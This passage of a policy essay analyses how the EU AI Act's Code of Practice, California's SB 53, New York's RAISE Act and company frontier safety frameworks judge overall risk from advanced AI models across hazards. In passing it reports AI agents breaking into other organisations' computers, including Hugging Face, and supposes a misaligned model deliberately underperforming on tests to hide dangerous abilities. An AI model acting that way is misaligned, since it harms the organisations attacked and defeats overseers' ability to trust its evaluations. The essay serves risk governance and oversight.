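The NRC sets a number for the total frequency of core damage. European rules for advanced AI also cover total risk, but don't give a number for it or a way to calculate it. A developer, which the rules call a provider, must show that each large-scale risk from its model is acceptable and that "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable too.

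The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what this duty means in practice. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, and assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. A company that doesn't sign the Code must comply with the Act in some other way. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission will draw on the Code when judging whether the company has complied.

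### What a provider must show

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps people cause attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables people to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

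The provider must also look for other systemic risks itself. It then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk. Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out how the provider decides whether the results are acceptable.

1. For each risk, the provider defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Outside the four named risks, the provider may use other criteria if tiers don't suit.
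2. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.
3. It justifies how this "ensures" that they are.
4. It applies the criteria to each risk with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that missed some of its abilities, and for safeguards that people get around.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon will be, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

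The provider sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, and the public gets at most a summary. In the report, the provider must detail the safety margins and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.

"Overall" here means the risk from one model, including its different versions. The chapter does not limit the total risk across all of a provider's models, or across all providers.

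### Abilities that don't add up

Measure 4.1 asks for a conclusion about total risk, but the tiers it requires measure ability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows the difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it as a template for developers, with these sample tiers:

| Risk | Sample tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
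| Chemical and biological weapons | Makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control (one of two tiers) | Completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank for the developer |

Eight hours of hacking and a doubling of research speed can't be added together because they measure different things. The 50% success rates don't help, since they describe performance on a test rather than the chance of an attack. To work out that chance from a success rate, an analyst would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, and how often safeguards and defenders would stop them. METR itself warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world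 harm.

The Code does connect ability to risk in two places. Its glossary defines a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk", so a provider that sets a tier should be able to state the level it intended. Measure 3.4 also requires an estimate of probability and severity for each risk. But the provider may give this estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", which are as hard to add up as abilities. If "unlikely" meant anything from 0.1% to 1% a year, four unlikely catastrophes could have a combined probability as high as 4%, which the same provider might well call likely.

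### Three readings of "overall"

The Code doesn't define the overall risk. A provider could consider it acceptable whenever the model stays below every critical tier, add up estimates of the separate risks, or make a general judgement.

These readings lead to different conclusions about a model just below the critical tier for all four risks. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the critical tier for any one risk corresponds to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and that the provider wants to keep the total below 2%. Model A is just below the threshold for that tier in all four risks, while Model B is just above it in one and far below it in the others.

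| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance from each risk | 0.9% for all four | 1.1% for one, 0.1% for the other three |
| Sum | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Below every tier? | Yes | No |
| Sum below 2%? | No | Yes |

If staying below every tier is enough, the provider can release Model A but not Model B, although A is probably more than twice as dangerous. The FAA's old launch rules had the same flaw. Measure 4.1 gives some support to the view that staying below every tier is enough, because it requires providers to apply their criteria "to each identified systemic risk" and doesn't require a separate criterion for the total. But on that reading, the words "and the overall systemic risk" would add nothing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets a different part of the Code, relies partly on the principle of *effet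 utile*, under which a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect. The same principle would count against treating the overall risk as automatically acceptable when each risk is below its tier.

A provider could still defend the approach if it had set the tiers to limit the total risk. Setting four tiers at 0.5% each, which is called Bonferroni allocation, would keep the total within 2%. The Code requires the provider to look for other risks, and if it identified a fifth, it would have to lower the tiers. It couldn't rely on its safety margins instead, because they exist to absorb errors in the separate assessments. A margin that is already covering an error can't also cover the effect of adding the risks together.

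Adding up the estimates would show that Model A's overall risk is too high. Overlap between the catastrophes is unlikely to change this, since the total would fall to 2% only if years with any catastrophe averaged 1.8 of them. But the result depends heavily on the estimates. If each 0.9% could be off by a factor of three, and all four were off in the same direction, the sum could be anywhere from 1.2% to 10.8%. A provider that wanted to release Model A could probably find defensible estimates that allowed it.

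Two careful providers making a general judgement might disagree about whether to approve Model A. But a general judgement can account for how abilities combine. A model that is nearly dangerous at both hacking and manipulation might talk an employee into revealing a password, then use it to break into a network. Separate tests could miss this route. The FAA asks aircraft manufacturers to look for combinations of lesser failures for the same reason.

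METR similarly reads the Code as requiring some process for aggregate risk but prescribing no particular method. On that reading, the provider chooses the method, and the AI Office can examine the provider's written justification.

Two methods would avoid probabilities. A provider could adopt a rule about combinations, such as allowing no more than one risk to be close to its line without extra safeguards. The rule would be arbitrary, but it would distinguish Model A from a model that is close to only one line. The provider could also compare the new model with an older one whose overall risk it had already accepted. If the new model is no more dangerous in any respect and replaces the old one, the total risk shouldn't rise. The Code allows such comparisons for each risk separately and grants exemptions from some testing based on them. However, a company's most advanced model is usually better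 than its predecessors at something. Models released before the Code was published can also serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

### What the sample framework and the companies do

In METR's sample, the developer promises not to proceed if "individual or aggregate systemic risks are unacceptable". The sample refers to three examples elsewhere for judging aggregate risk, but doesn't specify a method.

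A developer who followed all three examples would still have no rule for Model A. The first is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It covers only one type of outcome and leaves out a biological attack that damages no infrastructure. The second lists severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, but METR mentions no probabilities for them. The third, from the US standards agency NIST, suggests multiplying the impact of a risk by its likelihood. The results would add up to a total expected harm if every impact were in the same unit, but the suggestion, as METR quotes it, is a way to score a risk and sets no limit on the sum.

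METR revised the sample in November 2025 and added a blunter disclaimer that it doesn't believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The summary still requires the developer to find that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

The companies' own frameworks generally set a threshold for each risk but none for the overall risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five of these frameworks with Measure 4.1, which the institute summarises as requiring thresholds for "acceptable systemic risk". The final text requires less, since a provider can comply by using capability tiers without ever stating how much risk it accepts.

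### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could press providers to explain how they judge overall risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

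Since then, the Commission has been concerned mainly with a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Measure 4.2 expects providers to take the same steps without being told to. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

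None of the questions reported so far is about how a provider combined its risks, though the incidents show why this matters. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it was both a loss of control and a cyberattack. A provider that added up its four risks would have to count such an event under only one of them, as nuclear analysts do when an earthquake starts a fire. If a separate team assessed each risk, the loss-of-control and cyberattack teams might each assume that the other was covering it.

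Some company frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider go ahead with a more capable model because competitors have already released potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Without that restriction, each provider could cite the others' releases and call its own added risk small while the total risk kept growing.

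Even a determined regulator would struggle to check a provider's conclusion about the total risk. GovAI finds that providers' evaluations of biological risk alone are difficult to compare, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that criticises how the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, more modestly proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. The classification could include how each provider interprets "overall". Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company's "acceptable" meant a sum below 2% and another's meant that four risk tiers had not yet been reached.

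### The same wording for medical devices

The AI Act makes a similar demand of different systems, which it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 9(5), providers must reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and "the overall residual risk", is "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who judges or by what standard. Article 9(3) also limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, this means the overall risk excludes any hazard that no provider could reduce.

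These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The wording comes almost unchanged from the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which also requires manufacturers to make both "the residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk acceptable. Manufacturers usually meet that requirement by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

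ISO 14971 makes evaluating the overall risk a separate step. Before assessing the device, the manufacturer writes down a method for evaluating the overall residual risk and criteria for accepting it. After dealing with each hazard, the manufacturer applies that method to all the remaining risks together and weighs the result against the medical benefits. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer can add protections, change the device or narrow its intended use. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must still tell users about any significant risks that remain.

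The standard doesn't prescribe a formula. Its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, describes several approaches, including comparison with similar devices on the market and review by clinicians who know how people use the device. Manufacturers can also combine probabilities when several hazards lead to the same harm. Suppose an infusion pump could give a fatal overdose because of a software fault, a worn valve or a confusing keypad, each with a probability of 0.8 in a million uses. Each hazard would meet a limit of 1 in a million, but their combined probability of about 2.4 in a million would exceed a limit of 2 in a million for fatal overdoses. Adding the probabilities of different harms, such as an overdose and a skin infection, makes less sense, so manufacturers rely on judgement in those cases.

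Medical device practice therefore supports reading "overall" as a judgement, but a more disciplined one than the Code requires. A device manufacturer must set a criterion for the total risk in advance, whereas an AI provider only has to argue that its criteria for the separate risks also cover the total. The manufacturer can also draw on complaints and injuries from similar devices, while AI providers have no record of catastrophes to use for comparison. A device's risks and benefits are also easier to weigh against each other because the same patient usually receives both. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits, and an AI-assisted attack could kill people who never used the model.

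### Severity without probability in California and New York

Two American states have taken a different approach, defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe and leaving out any requirement on the total. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

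- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the first limit at 100 people and banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments in 2026 aligned the law with California's and removed that ban.

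Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify models with dangerous capabilities and to describe how they respond, but it doesn't require them to assess whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Unlike the European rules, the definition still describes a clear event for a joint target to limit, with the same severity for every route. The limits on casualties and property damage are also roughly comparable. At the $10 million per casualty assumed earlier for rocket launches, 50 casualties are equivalent to $500 million, half the property limit. A regulator could turn the definition into a complete joint target by adding "with a probability below 1 in 10,000 per model per year".

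But that target would cover less than the European list. Mass manipulation isn't among the three routes. Nor is a cyberattack in which criminals direct the model themselves, since the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. Ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people wouldn't count either, because the limit applies to a single incident. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general AI model, so a developer can't use that exclusion to disregard dangerous information merely because a competitor's model also provides it.

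## Company frameworks: a threshold for each danger and none for the total

California's law and the EU's Code both rely on frontier safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. In its framework, a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in some other way, and most have used abilities.

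### Four frameworks compared

The table describes the frameworks of four large developers as of the dates shown.

| Framework | Hazards with thresholds | What counts as reaching one | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The model has a described ability, or people rely on it heavily enough | Analyses the remaining risk in a public report and explains whether the benefits justify it |
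| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" ability | High: adds safeguards before release. Critical: adds them during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | A "critical capability level" | Strengthens security and safeguards, and reviews the safety case before release |
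| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | The model would make a specified attack possible, or much easier | Stops development, or withholds the model |

None of the four sets a maximum probability for any hazard or for all of them together. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest, because it describes misuse levels in terms of additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm can be added across hazards, but the company gives no figure for it.

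OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI (2026) still calls this document the foundation of its approach, but has added a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The second document has tiers for all four of the Code's risks, so the company now works with two lists of hazards.

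Each threshold leads to a decision about one ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. It would have reached the same conclusion whether Astra was far below the biological threshold or just short of it.

OpenAI once gave each model an overall rating, which under its first framework was the model's highest rating in any category. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because the model was medium for persuasion and low for everything else. A model that was medium in all four categories would have received the same rating. But the total probability is at least as high as the highest single probability, and it can be higher.

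### Anthropic's overall assessment

Anthropic goes furthest towards assessing total risk, though it has also withdrawn a promise to limit it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", but never defined an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

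GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. But GovAI leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, and expects the answer to depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, while both of OpenAI's documents have one.

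Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones, whereas the EU's Code considers one model at a time. For each hazard, the company analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then provides "an overall risk assessment" and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't specify how to combine the hazards or how much total risk would be too much.

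Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports as a way to "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives the ratings in words, not numbers. In August it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and rated automated research "low" too. It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

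The argument behind a rating can also use verbal probabilities instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If these terms meant 1% and 70%, the chance of unnoticed misalignment without effective prevention would be 0.3%. If they meant 5% and 55%, it would be 2.25%, more than seven times as high. Readers could therefore accept both claims and still disagree about whether that chance was low.

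Outside reviewers have examined these reports one hazard at a time. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the August risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic wants reviewers to comment on the overall level of risk, but its policy lets it give different sections to different reviewers, so every section could receive a competent review without any reviewer checking the total risk.

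### The 2025 evaluation

Other developers say less about acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations and reasons.

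The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Companies could therefore greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but copying would help least with risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had listed yet, and a joint target wouldn't cover those risks either.

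The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues did the evaluation at SaferAI, a non-profit, using criteria from a framework that some of them had helped to write. Different criteria could have produced a different median. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on how the criteria are weighted, because a reader can check whether a document states a limit. The evaluation predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added an overall assessment but no limit.

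### From acceptable risk to dangerous ability

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. A company would then model how an AI system could lead to that harm, and use the model to work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. It would rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for daily decisions.

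Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that five groups a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points on average. If safeguards would stop nine of every ten groups from getting useful help, the limit for a group that does get help rises to 0.2 points. The capability threshold therefore depends on the safeguards, and both depend on the guess of five groups. With 50 groups, both limits would be a tenth as high.

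The calculation also shows why developers prefer to test abilities. Even if 1,500 volunteers tried the whole task with the model's help and all failed, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success was below 0.2%. No company could run such a trial safely, but a company can test whether the model answers laboratory questions correctly or completes parts of the task.

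Limits should also be stricter for narrower categories, as Koessler and colleagues argue. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI has one category for both. If a regulator allowed a 0.1% risk for every category on a company's list, Anthropic would be allowed twice as much risk from these weapons as OpenAI. To treat the companies equally, the regulator would have to limit Anthropic's two categories to a combined 0.1%.

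Their case for setting risk limits is partly about incentives. A company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to accept whatever risk it finds in a finished model. A common measure of risk also helps the company spend its safety budget where the money will reduce risk most. And the company can replace an outdated safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays within the limit.

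Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, however, that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. AI also has so many good and bad uses that it is hard to model them all. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safety should cost and how to treat uncertainty. They conclude that, until the estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. That is sensible given how unreliable the estimates are, but it weakens the argument about incentives, because a company can set aside a limit that only informs its decision.

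Companies have adopted only parts of this proposal. Anthropic now asks for an argument about the remaining risk, instead of specifying a fixed list of safeguards for each future capability level. But it hasn't said how much risk it would accept, which is the proposal's first step. The EU's Code ties capability tiers to levels of risk, but lets companies describe those levels in words. An attempt to set common numerical thresholds followed in 2026.

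### Whether abilities are easier to measure

Developers' main argument for capability thresholds is that they can test abilities now. The thresholds also help them plan. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, says the idea grew out of a wish to make companies act urgently. If a company has said that it can't safely train a model with a certain ability until it has a certain safeguard, it has a strong reason to finish the safeguard in time.

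Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that abilities can be hard to measure too. One way to reach it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If capabilities normally improved ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

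In November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But the second statement is a forecast, and capability thresholds were supposed to reduce the need for forecasts.

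The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects that company frameworks imply unwarranted confidence. A table that matches abilities to safeguards suggests that the developer knows which abilities are dangerous, will notice them in time and knows how to contain them. This is a fair criticism of the more definite frameworks. Numerical limits could make the problem worse, because a limit of 0.1% looks more exact than "significantly more likely", even if both rest on the same guess about how many groups would attempt an attack.

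### Dangers that leave the list

A company can appear to reduce its total risk by removing a hazard from its list. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it because the company thought persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing because the old Critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

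If four hazards each had a probability of 1%, dropping one from a framework would lower the sum from 4% to 3% without reducing the actual risk. OpenAI's newer document for regulators includes harmful manipulation, but anyone adding up the risks in the Preparedness Framework alone would miss it.

The hazards that stay on a list may not be comparable. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. A model just below both thresholds could pose very different risks under each.

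Anthropic's other categories differ in kind. Its misalignment threshold concerns sabotage that would substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Automated research is dangerous largely because it could make all the other threats "develop very quickly". Adding the four probabilities would mix causes with their effects and could count one catastrophe several times. It would work better to add the probabilities of final outcomes, such as an attack that kills thousands, and treat sabotage and faster research as factors that raise them.

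### One failure behind several dangers

Several catastrophes could share a common cause, such as the theft of a model's weights or a universal jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. Anthropic's policy mentions jailbreaks and stolen weights under both of its weapons categories and under automated research.

In the earlier theft example, each hazard's probability already included the effect of theft, so the sum was nearly right. The danger is that separate teams will each assume the shared safeguards work. Suppose the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing, and each of four otherwise independent hazards has a 0.2% yearly chance if the safeguards hold and a 10% chance if they fail.

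| | If safeguards hold | If safeguards fail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 0.2% | 10% | 0.69% |
| At least one of the four | 0.8% | 34% | 2.5% |

If four teams assumed that safeguards worked, their estimates would total 0.8%, less than a third of the true figure. The union bound wouldn't correct this error, because it only adds up their estimates.

Assessing each hazard separately can also lead people to undervalue the shared safeguards. Halving their chance of failure, to 2.5%, would lower the probability of each hazard by about 0.25 percentage points and the total by about 0.84. A team responsible only for biological attack would count less than a third of this benefit, and might prefer a measure that cut the risk of biological attack by 0.3 points but left the other risks unchanged.

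In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added risk may have been slight. But Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was still open, and it could not have allowed for the gap in its rating because nobody had noticed it.

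A misaligned model is a more troublesome common cause, because it could corrupt the estimates as well as cause harm. If it deliberately did badly on tests, it could appear to be below the cyber, biological and research thresholds at once. Safety margins chosen separately for each hazard would offer little protection, since the errors would all understate the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that much of the key evidence would then be suspect. A developer could partly guard against this by using evidence that the model can't easily influence, such as tests run by outsiders or limits on what the model can access.

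### Risk compared with what already exists

Developers can also overlook the total risk by measuring only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. The comparison is reasonable for some decisions. If a freely available model already gives dangerous help, withholding another with the same abilities may protect almost nobody. Meta applied this reasoning in its 2025 framework by assessing whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack.

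Limiting the risk each new model adds does not limit the total if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose the yearly risk from all available models is 1%, and each new model may add at most 0.2 percentage points. After ten releases the risk could be 3%, although every release met the limit. Small changes to a nuclear reactor can add up in the same way, so the NRC considers their cumulative effect. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry.

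A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI tracks harms that people couldn't have caused with the tools of about 2021. But these baselines only determine whether a danger counts or whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI may still relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than that competitor, which doesn't require much if the competitor's safeguards are very weak.

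Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. If it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument while the industry's risk is high, it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument without public notice, but they don't limit the total risk.

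Marginal risks can't be added up to find that total either. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker who lost access to one would switch to the other. Together, the models create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero because withdrawing its model would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would remove the whole 1%. A regulator would have to assess the two models together to find that 1% risk.

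## Common thresholds in numbers: the 2026 attempt

Companies' thresholds can't be compared or added up while each company describes dangers in its own terms. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express the thresholds on common scales that outsiders could check. They wanted a minimum standard for all companies in three areas. They produced a dollar estimate for cyberattacks and a speed limit for automated AI research, but no figure for biological weapons.

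### From attacks to dollars

For cyberattack, they divide the world's cybercrime into ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. The expected harm from each pathway is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, added up over the pathways. That sum is then multiplied by an exposure factor for how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, 2 for published weights and less than 1 for restricted access.

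The starting point is an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm is estimated for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI, with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill mass attacks | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
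| Fraud, and ransomware against smaller businesses | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Phishing alone accounts for $19.2 billion of the added harm. This estimate assumes that AI adds 16 million attempts a year, 20% of a baseline of 80 million, and that 12% of the added attempts succeed at a cost of $10,000 each.

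With published weights, the total doubles to $135.8 billion. It falls to $39.3 billion with safety filters, $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access, and under $0.01 billion if the model stays inside the company. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the property-damage limit in California's SB 53. To stay below that limit, a developer would have to reduce attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). The figure would be 7.4% or 0.74% at the two ends of the baseline's interval.

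### How much of this is assumed

Only the $500 billion total and the results of some hacking tests come from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the other main inputs themselves. They picked the numbers for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, and they assumed how many attempts AI adds, most of the success rates and all the exposure factors. Under these assumptions, vetting customers reduces exposure to about 0.5% of what it would be with public access, below the required 1.5%. But nobody has measured whether vetting works that well, so they offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

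Their firmest conclusion is that public access exceeds $1 billion. At the central baseline, the estimate would have to be 68 times too high for that to be wrong. That would mean AI adds about 0.3% to the number of phishing attempts instead of 20%, with similar reductions everywhere else.

The exact total is much less certain. The calculation counts only new attempts, so it assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from AI. If their success rates rose to match those of the new attempts in the first three rows of the table, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defenders prevented three quarters of the added harm in the first two rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

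There are two conflicting estimates of how often attacks on large companies succeed. The calculation uses 60%, because Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Multiplying experts' estimates for the separate phases of an attack gives only 8.4%, which would lower the total to $52.4 billion. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the sevenfold difference.

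### The trigger for extra safeguards

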